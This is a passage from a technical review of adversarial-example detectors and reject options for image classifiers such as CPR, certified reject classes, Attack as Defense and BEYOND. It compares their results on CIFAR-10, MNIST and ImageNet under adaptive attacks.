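- A step loss treats the refusal of a change up to a chosen fraction of the budget as an error, and the refusal of a larger one as free.
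- A ramp loss charges (1 − r/ε)^t, so with t = 2 a refusal at half the budget costs a quarter of an error.

Under either rule, the attacker picks whichever outcome gives the system the higher loss, a wrong answer or a refusal. When Chen and colleagues penalised refusals of CIFAR-10 images changed by up to a twentieth of the budget, CCAT's loss rose from 72% to 100%. An attacker could make it fail on every image with a change of at most 0.4/255, which is less than one brightness step in a stored photograph.

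Their own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), adds a rejection test to a classifier that has already been adversarially trained. It runs a short PGD attack within a small radius of each incoming image and rejects the image if the predicted class changes. This is a practical version of the detector in Tramèr's Theorem 5, with PGD in place of the exhaustive search. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, and the attack runs for ten steps. A larger radius would reject more adversarial images but also more clean ones.

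By the same argument as in Tramèr's proof, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could beat a perfect check only if the classifier already fails at 6.6/255. On MNIST the radius is 0.1, so adding the check to a classifier trained to withstand changes of 0.3 should give a system that withstands 0.4. Chen and colleagues observed this in practice. At 0.4, the classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 0%, while the system with CPR had a robust accuracy with detection of 90.4%.

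The PGD check can fail, so Chen and colleagues also designed attacks that search for misclassified images on which it does. On SVHN, these attacks lowered the score to 55.8%, from 64.2% under AutoAttack.

### What the reject option adds to plain adversarial training

Chen and colleagues tested all these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same kinds of adaptive attack, and set each threshold so that the system refused about 5% of the clean images it classified correctly. The total refusal rate on clean images is higher because the systems also refuse many that they would have misclassified. The table's column for correct answers combines the refusal rate with the accuracy on accepted images.

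| Method | Clean images refused | Clean images answered correctly | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Robust accuracy with detection, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no refusals | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 78.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 84.7% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Rectified rejection | 12.1% | 78.6% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
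| Adversarial training with CPR | 9.6% | 80.5% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, no refusals | 0% | 82.1% | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| TRADES with CPR | 9.6% | 78.0% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

CPR is the only method here with a clear gain. It raised robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 by about nine percentage points, but lowered the share of clean images the system answered correctly by about four points. Rectified rejection did no better than a plain confidence threshold. The attacks covered 1,000 test images, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

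The gain from CPR depends on not counting refusals as errors. If refusing any attacked image counts as an error, CPR's score with the classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method falls to at most 44.4%, three points below the same classifier without CPR. An attacker who only wants to stop the service therefore does slightly better against CPR. On MNIST, where small networks can classify even heavily altered images correctly, CPR also did worse than a TRADES classifier with a confidence threshold. Its ramp loss with t = 2 was 13.0%, compared with 7.5% for the TRADES classifier, because CPR refused many heavily altered images that the other system classified correctly.

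CPR also makes every prediction slower. Its ten PGD steps need ten forward and ten backward passes, plus two forward passes for the predictions themselves. An undefended classifier needs one forward pass.

These results are consistent with Tramèr's theorem. Under the theorem, a robust accuracy with detection of 57% at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% already known in 2022. The choice of classifier also matters more than the reject option. Today's best classifiers have higher robust accuracy at 8/255 than either system with CPR, without rejecting any inputs. CPR works with any classifier, so a developer could add it to one of these, but the gain might differ from the nine points it added in 2023.

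Later work on abstention does not always assume the same attacker. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies learners that may abstain when an attacker gives them correctly labelled but misleading examples. For norm-bounded changes, Vashagh and Razavi-Far partly motivate their 2026 verifier by citing models that can both classify and reject inputs.

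### Certified classifiers with reject classes

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained classifiers with an extra reject class and proved, image by image, that no allowed change could make the classifier give a wrong answer instead of rejecting the image. They considered proofs necessary because adaptive attacks had broken most earlier detectors. Such a proof, called a certificate, does not depend on the strength of the test attacks.

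Let s_k be the network's score for class k on the altered image x + δ, y the correct class and ⊥ the reject class. The system is certified on an image if, for every wrong class k:

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max( s_y − s_k, s_⊥ − s_k ) ≥ 0

In words, for every allowed change, either the correct class or the reject class scores at least as high as k. It can be the correct class for some changes and the reject class for others.

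The method proves this without trying every change by using interval bound propagation. It replaces each colour value with the range that the attacker can reach, then computes the resulting range at every layer of the network. For example, suppose a unit in the first layer computes twice one colour value minus another, and the two values are 120 and 100. With a budget of 8 steps, the first can be anything from 112 to 128 and the second anything from 92 to 108, so the unit's output lies between 116 and 164. The ranges at the last layer bound the final scores. The calculation is fast, but it treats the units in each layer as if they could all reach their extremes at once. The bounds therefore become looser with every layer, and some safe images fail certification.

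The training loss has three parts. Two of them are the ordinary loss on clean images and the worst-case loss of adversarial training. The third covers the reject class:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of min( L(θ, x + δ, y), L(θ, x + δ, ⊥) )

Grosse and colleagues trained the network to put every attacked image in an extra "attack" class. Here the network can achieve a low loss by choosing either the correct class or the reject class, whichever is easier for that change. Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly, so training minimises an upper bound on it, calculated from the same intervals.

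*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extended this to several reject classes. It illustrates the advantage with inputs on a line, where clean data cluster around 0 and attacked data around −10 and 10. A network with one layer and one reject class can draw only one boundary, so it misses one of the attacked clusters and gets about 34% of inputs wrong. With two reject classes, it can separate both attacked clusters from the clean data, and the error falls below 10%. A deeper network could do the same with one reject class, but each extra layer would loosen the bounds.

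Adding more reject classes does not always help. Training often makes several of them respond to the same attacks, and on CIFAR-10 a small network with ten reject classes did worse than one with a single reject class. Baharlouei and colleagues corrected this by penalising reject classes that contribute too little. The results below are for larger networks on CIFAR-10, all checked with interval bounds.

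| Certified training | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reject class | 49.5% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| No reject class, tighter training bounds | 46.0% | 33.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| One reject class | 44.4% | 36.4% | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Several reject classes | 43.3% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 35.4% |

The reject class helped most at the larger budget. Compared with the better classifier without one, a single reject class added about three points at 8/255 and nine at 16/255, where it barely reduced clean accuracy. Additional reject classes added another two to three points. A slower, more precise proof method raised the certified share for several reject classes to 42.5% and 37.2%, but the other rows do not include that improvement.

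The certified shares can exceed robust accuracy with detection because the certification condition also accepts a system that refuses the clean image. A system that refused everything would score 100%. At 16/255, the system with several reject classes is certified on 35.4% of images but classifies only 33.8% of clean images correctly, so at least 1.7% of the test images must be clean ones that the system refused. By Tramèr's definition, its score could be no higher than 33.8%. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' condition also accepts refusals of clean images, so the 37% in Tramèr's comparison of certified defences, against 39% for a classifier at half the budget, may include some refused clean images.

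The extra class seems to add little without the proofs. Chen and colleagues trained a network on the same three-part loss, but used PGD attacks instead of interval bounds. The network rejected 2.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Its robust accuracy with detection was 46.7% at 8/255, compared with 47.6% for plain adversarial training, but it classified slightly more clean images correctly (86.3% against 84.8%).

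Baharlouei and colleagues also compared their certified system with plain adversarial training under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255. The attack succeeded on 60.3% of images against their system and 68.5% against the adversarially trained classifier. On clean images, their system was correct 43.6% of the time and the adversarially trained classifier 50.2%. But Mądry and colleagues' own network in 2017 classified far more clean images correctly than that classifier, and its accuracy under a shorter PGD attack was higher than the certified system's under the 100-step attack.

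## Detectors that measure closeness to the decision boundary

CPR, the rejection test of Chen and colleagues, in effect measures how close an image is to a decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's output changes from one class to another. Other detectors use the same signal on existing classifiers. These detectors should work better on an adversarially trained classifier, because adversarial training moves the boundaries away from clean images.

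### Why attacked images lie near a boundary

Many attacks stop soon after the classifier gives a wrong answer. The altered image then lies just inside the region of the wrong class, and a small further change moves it back out. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhe Zhao and colleagues measured this closeness to the boundary with CLEVER, a statistical estimate of the smallest change that would alter an image's class. They scored 100 clean images from each dataset, as well as images altered by four attack methods. One of these, BIM, repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does.

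| Images | CLEVER score, MNIST | CLEVER score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.56 | 0.385 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| C&W | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

C&W minimises the change to each image, so its images lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, while FGSM always makes the largest change allowed, so its images can land well beyond it. On CIFAR-10, FGSM images scored only slightly lower than clean ones, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

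The gap between clean and attacked images should be larger on an adversarially trained classifier. Suppose a clean image lies at distance r from the nearest boundary and the attacker can move it by up to ε. Reaching a boundary takes at least r of that movement, so the attacked image can end at most ε − r beyond it. If ε is 8 and an ordinary classifier's boundary is 1 away, the attacked image can end up 7 beyond the boundary, much farther from it than the clean image was. If adversarial training has moved the boundary to a distance of 6, the attacked image can end at most 2 beyond it.

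If r is more than half of ε, every successful attack therefore ends closer to a boundary than the clean image was. The same factor of two appears in Tramèr's Theorem 5, which shows how to build a detector from a classifier that is robust at half the detector's budget. If r is less than half of ε, as it usually is on an ordinary classifier, the attacker can choose how far past the boundary to go.

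Two detectors from 2019 show how much this choice matters. Hu and colleagues relied partly on the opposite assumption and flagged images that needed too many steps to attack. Roth and colleagues flagged images whose class scores shifted unusually under random noise. Tailored attacks defeated both. The attack on Roth's detector altered each image until its class scores resembled those of a clean image from another class, and the final version of the attack escaped detection every time. Scores are much harder to match on an adversarially trained classifier, so Roth's detector might do better there, but the researchers who defeated it left that question open.

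### Counting the steps of an attack

CLEVER is too slow for a detector. It took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a 2016 graphics card. *Attack as Defense* therefore replaces it with the number of steps that a standard attack needs to change the image's class. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The developer runs BIM on 1,000 clean images and records how many steps each one takes.
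2. From the spread of these counts, the developer sets a threshold below which about 10% of clean images fall.
3. In use, the detector runs BIM on each incoming image and flags it if the class changes in fewer steps than the threshold.

This version needs no attacked images for training. A larger version runs four different attacks and flags an image if at least two of them succeed unusually quickly.

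The detector worked best on the attacks that end closest to the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80.3% clean accuracy, its AUC was 0.71 for FGSM, 0.86 for BIM, 0.96 for JSMA and 0.998 for C&W, the same order as the CLEVER scores. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low FGSM score to the weak classifier, since many clean images were also easy to attack. They suggest adversarial training as one remedy.

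*Attack as detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, gives the true-positive rates of the detector that combines four attacks, measured on attacked images that changed the classifier's answer. DeepFool is another attack that looks for a short path across the boundary.

| Dataset | Clean images flagged | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.7% |
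| CIFAR-10 | 9.8% | 70.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet | 11.8% | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% | 96.4% |

These false-positive rates are well above the 1% that Carlini and Wagner recommend for comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the threshold on MNIST until the detector flagged only 1.2% of clean images, its average detection rate fell from 98.7% to 86%.

### Attack as Defense on an adversarially trained classifier

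An attacker who knows about this detector needs images that are hard to push back across the boundary. To make them, Zhao and colleagues raised κ, a setting of the C&W attack that specifies how far the wrong class must lead before the attack counts as finished. As κ rose from 0 to 8 on CIFAR-10, the average number of BIM steps needed to change an attacked image's class rose from 1.4 to 34, and the ℓ2 size of the attacker's change rose from 0.41 to 0.99. In another of their CIFAR-10 tests, the detector used a threshold of 35 steps, which flagged about a quarter of clean images. An attacker may therefore be able to evade the detector on an ordinary classifier with a fairly small change.

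They then applied the detector to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and limited the attacker to an ℓ2 change of 1.6.

| Setting κ | Attack success, adversarial training alone | Attack success with the detector added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 0% |
| 10 | 21% | at most 3% |
| 15 or more | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 72% to 0%, comes from κ = 0. This is the ordinary C&W attack, which is not designed to evade the detector and leaves its images almost on the boundary, where the detector works best. The fall from 21% to at most 3% is the fairer result for an adaptive attack. Zhao and colleagues used a second detector, for large changes, only on MNIST, although the paper's introduction gives the impression that it was part of this defence. The improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore came from counting steps.

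This pattern fits the distance argument. On this classifier, images just across the boundary are easy to detect, and pushing an image far across it takes a larger change than the attacker is allowed. But we can't tell how much of this is due to adversarial training, because Zhao and colleagues did not report how well the same adaptive attack works against the detector on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. They did test the detector without adversarial training on MNIST, where it caught every attacked image up to κ = 15 and about 97% at κ = 20.

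The adaptive attack was also quite weak. It used the same κ for every image, and the 3% is the highest success rate for any single setting. An attacker could instead choose the best κ for each image. The attack also raised the number of steps only indirectly, through the classifier's confidence. Zhao and colleagues dismissed a direct attack on the step count as infeasible because the count does not change smoothly with the image. Many earlier defences had the same property, and attackers defeated them by optimising a smooth substitute.

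Tramèr's audit method gives another reason for caution. Mądry and colleagues' classifier gets about 13% of clean images wrong. If the detector also flagged 10% of clean images on this classifier, and no attack succeeded more than 3% of the time, the system would have at least 74% robust accuracy with detection at an ℓ2 budget of 1.6. By Theorem 4, there would then be a classifier with 74% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.8. The best classifier in Tramèr's 2022 audit reached 66% at 0.85. The implied figure is high for a defence built around a network from 2017, though not absurd.

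Later work has not settled the matter. The abstract of the 2024 journal version repeats the claim of 0% attack success. A comparison published in October 2026 found that the detector caught 90% to 93% of BIM images on an ImageNet classifier and wrongly flagged 11.2% of clean ones, but the BIM attack was not adapted to the detector.

### A bound on the attacked image's margin

That comparison comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. They use the distance argument to bound the margin, which is the chosen class's lead over the runner-up.

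Let x be a clean image that the classifier puts in class y with margin q(x), and x̂ an attacked copy that it puts in class j with margin q(x̂). The score for y is at least q(x) higher than the score for j on the clean image, and at least q(x̂) lower on the attacked copy. The changes in the two scores must therefore add up to at least q(x) + q(x̂).

The network's Lipschitz constant L limits how far the scores can move. It is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change, so if the image moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, the list of class scores moves by at most L × ε. If two of the scores change by amounts a and b, the whole list moves by at least √(a² + b²), and a + b is never more than √2 times that length. Combining these facts gives:

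q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 × L × ε

For example, when L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the two margins can add up to at most 0.71. If the clean image has a margin of 0.5, an attacked copy can have a margin of at most 0.21. If the clean margin is more than 0.71, no attack within the budget can succeed, which is the usual certificate for a robust classifier.

The system receives only one input z, with no information about whether it is clean or what the original image was. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, a clean margin of 0, and refuse any input whose own margin is below √2 × L × ε. The rule refuses every input whose class the bound cannot prove constant within ε. This includes every successful attack, because the clean original lies within ε of the attacked image and has a different class.

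Theorem 5 uses the same rule with half the radius. If the two margins add up to at most √2 × L × ε, they cannot both exceed half that limit. A system that refuses images with margins below half the limit therefore catches every successful attack on an image it would accept when clean. Zhang and colleagues need the full radius because they also want to catch attacks on images that the system would refuse even when clean.

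### Fully certified, sample-wise and empirical protection

The guarantee holds for every attack only if L is known. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on SortNet, a type of network designed so that L is 1. On CIFAR-10, the detector's true-positive rate was 100%, as the proof requires. It also rejected 10.5% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5.

They report much higher refusal rates, 22%, 59% and 86% at the same budgets, for a baseline that refuses images whose certified radius is below ε. This is puzzling because the two rules are the same inequality in different forms, so they should refuse the same images when the network and constants are the same. The paper does not explain the difference, which might come from using different constants to convert margins into distances. Its discussion also gives the certified detector a false-positive rate of 35%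 to 41% at 0.5, but these figures belong to the two approximate detectors below.

For an ordinary network, nobody can compute a useful value of L. Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input by running a ten-step attack within ε of z. If the attack ends at z′, and q(z′) is the remaining lead of z's original class there (negative if another class has overtaken it), the estimate L′ satisfies:

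√2 × L′ × ε = q(z) − q(z′)

The detector flags z if q(z) + q(z′) is at most √2 × L′ × ε. Substituting the estimate gives q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which holds exactly when q(z′) ≤ 0. The Lipschitz constant cancels out, so the basic detector flags an input if the defender's own attack changes its class. This makes it similar to CPR with a larger radius, and to Attack as Defense with a limit on the number and total length of the steps.

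A second version also moves z towards a point where its class has a larger lead and uses that point in the bound. Zhang and colleagues call this point the local centroid. According to the published formula, this version flags every input that the basic detector flags, and sometimes others.

For these detectors, Zhang and colleagues count a refusal as certified if L′ is at least as large as the bound requires for that pair of clean and attacked images. On an ordinary VGG16, a standard network design, the detectors caught all successful BIM attacks on CIFAR-10, and 62% to 83% of these refusals were certified. Zhang and colleagues call the rest empirical protection.

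Sample-wise certification is much weaker than an ordinary certificate, because it applies only to one attacked image that the detector has already refused. Checking the condition also requires the clean original, so the operator of a real system could never tell which refusals were certified. The certified share also depends on the attack. At a budget of 0.1, it was 76% for the basic detector against BIM and only 9% against an attack that maximised the wrong class's margin. A more thorough search by the defender raised the 9% to 98%, but it also produced more false positives and required more computation.

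They used the margin-maximising attack as their adaptive test. On the ordinary VGG16, it never got past either detector. On an ImageNet classifier, it fooled the system on up to 2.8% of images with the basic detector and 0.9% with the centroid version. The attack makes the wrong answer as confident as possible, but unlike Chen and colleagues' attacks on CPR, it does not look for images on which the defender's ten-step search fails.

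### The same detector on ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

Zhang and colleagues also ran the direct comparison that Zhao and colleagues left out. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 VGG16 with PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, added the same two detectors, and compared the results with those for the ordinary VGG16. Each cell in the table gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate. The true-positive rates count only attacks that changed the classifier's answer.

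| Budget ε | Ordinary, basic detector | Ordinary, centroid detector | Adversarially trained, basic detector | Adversarially trained, centroid detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% / 15.3% | 100% / 15.6% | 92.0% / 4.0% | 99.0% / 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% / 29.5% | 100% / 29.9% | 94.9% / 7.0% | 99.2% / 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 100% / 74.8% | 100% / 75.8% | 97.0% / 18.0% | 99.0% / 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% / 92.7% | 100% / 93.6% | 98.4% / 29.8% | 99.6% / 32.2% |

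With the centroid detector at a budget of 0.5, adversarial training reduced the false-positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2%, while the true-positive rate stayed above 99%. A system that refuses about 30% of clean images can handle attacks with a budget of 0.1 on the ordinary classifier and 0.5 on the adversarially trained one. This is strong evidence that adversarial training helps this kind of detector.

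The fall in the basic detector's false-positive rate from 92.7% to 29.8% was almost inevitable. The detector refuses a clean image whenever a short attack changes its class, so its false-positive rate is the success rate of that attack on clean images, which adversarial training is meant to lower. The fall therefore confirms that adversarial training made the classifier more robust, which directly benefits the detector. Zhang and colleagues also made the classifier more robust by training the VGG16 on images with random noise, which lowered the basic detector's false-positive rate at 0.5 to 43.9%, with a true-positive rate of 100%.

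The true-positive rates are less informative than they look, because a perfect search would flag every successful attack. The clean original is always within reach and has a different class. On the adversarially trained classifier, the basic detector missed 8% of successful attacks at the smallest budget because its ten-step search did not find a nearby input with a different class. The attacks on this classifier were ordinary PGD, and the margin-maximising attack was reported only for ordinary classifiers. It is therefore unknown how well the combination of adversarial training and detection would withstand an adaptive attack.

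Zhang and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy of either VGG16 model, so the share of clean images that the whole system classifies correctly is unknown. With the centroid detector at a budget of 0.5, it is at most 67.8%, because the system rejects the other 32.2%.

If one image in a thousand were a successful attack, only about one in 320 refused images would be an attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals are acceptable where there is a fallback. That is plausible for an access system that can ask for a second form of identification, but a vehicle could hardly operate if it had to make a safe stop for a third of clean images.

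### What the detector adds to the classifier

If the defender's search is perfect and uses the full radius ε, the system accepts a clean image only when the classifier gives the same class everywhere within ε of it. If that class is correct, the classifier alone also labels every attacked copy within ε correctly. By Tramèr's measure, the system's robust accuracy with detection at ε therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε.

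The detector prevents wrong answers on the other images only by rejecting those images, even when nobody has attacked them. That can be worthwhile if a wrong answer is much worse than a rejection. Tramèr's measure counts these images as failures with or without the detector, because the system never classifies them both correctly and robustly.

This changes if the system halves the radius, as Theorem 5 allows, and searches only within 0.25 for a budget of 0.5. On the adversarially trained VGG16, the basic detector refused 29.8% of clean images at a radius of 0.5 and 18.0% at 0.3, so it would refuse fewer than 18.0% at 0.25. With a perfect search, robust accuracy with detection at 0.5 would then be roughly 12 points higher than the classifier's own robust accuracy, which is close to the nine points that CPR gained with its own reduced radius.

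A more robust classifier would also reduce refusals. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer correctly classifies 97% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 86% of attacked ones at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If a check at the full radius used a search as strong as the attacks in that test, it would refuse between 11% and 14% of clean images, less than half the rate on the adversarially trained VGG16.

At the more common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this approach is practical only on a robust classifier. On the ordinary VGG16, the centroid detector rejected 90.5% of clean images even at 2/255. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the ℓ∞ norm, which makes the Lipschitz constant larger. But a detector that didn't estimate that constant would also reject most clean images, because small ℓ∞ attacks can change an ordinary classifier's answer on most images. On the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which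 has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, a comparable check would reject between 20% and 26% of clean images at a radius of 8/255, and fewer at 4/255.

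## Anomaly detectors placed on adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training helps detectors that measure closeness to a decision boundary, because it moves the boundaries away from clean images. With an adversarially trained classifier, Zhang and colleagues' detector refused about a third as many clean images as it did without adversarial training. The effect is harder to predict for detectors that look for side effects of an attack, such as unusual activity inside the network or an answer that changes when the image is blurred. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs more stable, which could make the remaining attacks easier to spot, but could also remove the instability that these detectors look for.

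### Detectors that distort the image

Feature squeezing, the method of Weilin Xu and colleagues that appeared in Tramèr's audit, runs the classifier on the original image and on a simplified copy, which may be slightly blurred or have fewer brightness levels. It flags the image if the two outputs differ too much. Simplification often undoes an attack but usually doesn't change the class assigned to a clean image.

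*A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert, 2019) describes a related detector. It joins the classifier's probabilities for several distorted copies of an image into one long list, then compares this with the average list for clean training images of the class that the classifier chose. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is close to 1 when their patterns match and close to 0 when they have little in common. Suppose an altered stop sign makes the classifier answer "speed limit". If blurring the image changes the answer back to "stop", its list will differ greatly from the average list for speed limit signs.

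They tested both detectors before and after adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 and on a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. They trained for only a few passes over the data, replacing half of each batch with FGSM images newly generated against the current network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 (about 10/255). They then repeated every attack against the retrained classifier. The table gives the AUC before and after this training.

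| Dataset and attack | Feature squeezing, before | Feature squeezing, after | Cennamo and colleagues' detector, before | Cennamo and colleagues' detector, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, C&W | 0.966 | 0.884 | 0.998 | 0.933 |
| Traffic signs, FGSM 0.01 | 0.937 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.958 |
| Traffic signs, FGSM 0.04 | 0.736 | 0.895 | 0.741 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
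| CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.01 | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.842 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.04 | 0.749 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.784 |

On traffic signs, C&W images became harder to detect and strong FGSM images became much easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, most changes were small, but feature squeezing became clearly worse at detecting weak FGSM images, and the other detector became clearly better at detecting strong ones.

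The distance from the boundary may explain the pattern on traffic signs. Before adversarial training, the classifier had an average confidence of 52% on C&W images and 92% on strong FGSM images. As in Zhao and colleagues' measurements, the C&W images evidently lay closer to a boundary, where a little blurring can change the classification. If adversarial training moves the boundaries outwards, an FGSM image would end up less deep in the wrong region, so its classification would be less stable. A C&W attack would have to make a larger change to reach the boundary, and a larger change is more likely to survive blurring. Cennamo and colleagues did not measure either effect. They attribute the poorer C&W results to the retrained classifiers' slightly lower clean accuracy, but that explanation fits badly, because clean accuracy fell by only one point on traffic signs, where the AUC dropped, and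 by three points on CIFAR-10, where the AUC hardly changed.

The retrained classifiers were also far from robust. Under C&W they classified 14% of CIFAR-10 images and 4% of traffic signs correctly, almost the same as before retraining. Even on strong FGSM images, which they had trained on, their accuracy was only 28% and 32%. The experiment therefore shows how the detectors respond to a small change in an ordinary classifier. It also used no attack designed to evade the detectors.

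### Attacked images that look likely to the network

Anomaly detectors usually rely on attacked images being unusual. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), for instance, gives adversarial samples as an example of inputs from regions where real data are rare. Beadini and Masi, in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (2023), found that the network's own scores can suggest the opposite. They calculated the energy of each image x from the classifier's scores s_k for the classes:

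E(x) = −log Σ_k exp( s_k(x) )

A low energy means that the network, read as a model of what images look like, assigns x a high probability. The energy is roughly minus the highest score. If an ordinary network gives a clean photograph of a cat a score of 10 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", its energy is about −10. An untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong class, keeps raising the classifier's error even after the answer is wrong. It might change the scores to 2 for "cat" and 25 for "dog", which lowers the energy to about −25, so the network assigns the altered image a much higher probability than the original.

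Beadini and Masi found that PGD images had much lower energies than clean ones, and that more attack steps lowered them further. Lower energy means the model rates an image as more likely, so a detector that looked for unlikely images would have missed these attacks. Beadini and Masi built a detector that flags images whose energy is too low, and it caught 98.4% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 while flagging 1.6% of clean ones. They then defeated it by adding a term to the attack that keeps the energy high. Under this attack, the energies of clean and attacked images largely overlapped on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the classifier's accuracy still fell to 0%.

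They took these measurements on ordinary networks. Adversarial training should shrink the gap, and *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) helps to explain why. That paper tracks a slightly different energy, defined for an image together with its correct label and equal to minus the correct class's score. In the example, the attack raises this energy from −10 to −2. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, each attack raised the energy of the altered images and each weight update lowered it again, until the energy was almost flat around real images.

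On an adversarially trained network, the same attack might reach only 6 for "cat" and 7 for "dog". The answer is still wrong, but E(x) is now about −7.3, much closer to the clean image's −10. This smaller difference would be harder for a score-based detector to find, whether it flags high or low values of E(x), and easier for the attacker to hide.

### A detector with a network of its own

*GraphRectify* (2026) points out that a detector that reads a classifier's internal features is tied to that classifier, and that if the classifier changes, the number and distribution of its features may change too. A developer who replaces an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one therefore has to refit the detector.

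He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, avoid this by taking most of the signal from a second network. Their detector, BEYOND, works as follows:

1. It makes 50 altered copies of the incoming image by flipping, cropping, recolouring or converting it to greyscale.
2. A self-supervised network, which has learned without labels to represent an image and its altered copies similarly, processes the image and all the copies.
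3. A small classifier on top of that network labels each copy, and the detector counts how many labels match the main classifier's answer for the original image.
4. The detector also counts how many copies have a representation similar to the original's.
5. If either count is too low, it flags the image.

The label count compares the main classifier with a second classifier, much as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier does, but this second classifier has had no adversarial training. Making the main classifier more robust affects which attacks reach the detector but not the second classifier itself.

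He et al. added BEYOND to four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from 2020 and 2021 and tested them with AutoAttack, which did not target the detector. The last column is calculated from the other two, as the gain from the detector divided by the classifier's error rate under attack.

| Classifier's robust accuracy | With BEYOND | Share of the classifier's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 66.2% | 84.4% | 54% |
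| 64.7% | 83.8% | 54% |
| 64.1% | 81.5% | 48% |
| 62.2% | 81.3% | 51% |

A gain of 17 to 19 points is large, but the detector caught only about half of the errors. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it flagged 93% of AutoAttack images at 8/255, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

Part of the difference comes from errors that occur without any attack. The four classifiers get 8% to 12% of clean images wrong, and those images may contain no trace of an attack. The remaining errors come from attacks that adversarial training failed to stop, which are not a random sample. Some start from images that were already hard to classify. Others may really make the image resemble another class, like the altered images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study that people could no longer recognise. A second network may well agree with the wrong answer on such images.

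Against this fixed attack, adversarial training did not improve the complete system and may have made it worse. The ordinary classifier was wrong on nearly every attacked image, but the detector caught 93% of them, while the systems that combined adversarial training with a detector handled 81% to 84%. If the 93% covers only images that the classifier got right when clean, measuring the combined systems the same way would raise their figures, but to no more than 92%.

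### What adaptive attacks change

The ranking reverses when the attacker knows about the detector. He and colleagues used OPGD and SPGD, the same attacks used to test RADAR. At 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the system's robust accuracy was 13.8% under OPGD and 8.0% under SPGD with an ordinary classifier, compared with 94.5% and 91.5% with an adversarially trained one.

Most of this improvement comes from the classifier. Without any detector, the four classifiers above still correctly classify, under AutoAttack, 70% to 72% of the images that they classify correctly when clean. Evading BEYOND would not change that.

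The rest of the improvement is less certain because, as with RADAR, the score was higher under the attack that takes account of the detector (94.5%) than under AutoAttack, which ignores it (81% to 84%). This suggests that the adaptive attack missed changes that would have worked. The two tests may count images differently, but even if the adaptive test left out every image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, doing the same for AutoAttack would raise its figures to 92% at most. He and colleagues do not name the classifier in the adaptive tests. If it was one of the four, the detector adds at most 17 to 19 points to its robust accuracy at this threshold, and a better attack could reduce that.

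They also report that BEYOND slightly raises accuracy on clean images, from 92.2% to 92.8% for the most robust classifier. But they count a refusal as correct if the classifier would have been wrong. If the detector refuses 5% of clean images, its usual setting, the two figures imply that this 5% is made up of 2.8% that the classifier would have got wrong and 2.2% that it would have got right. The system then answers about 90% of clean images correctly, two percentage points fewer than the classifier alone.

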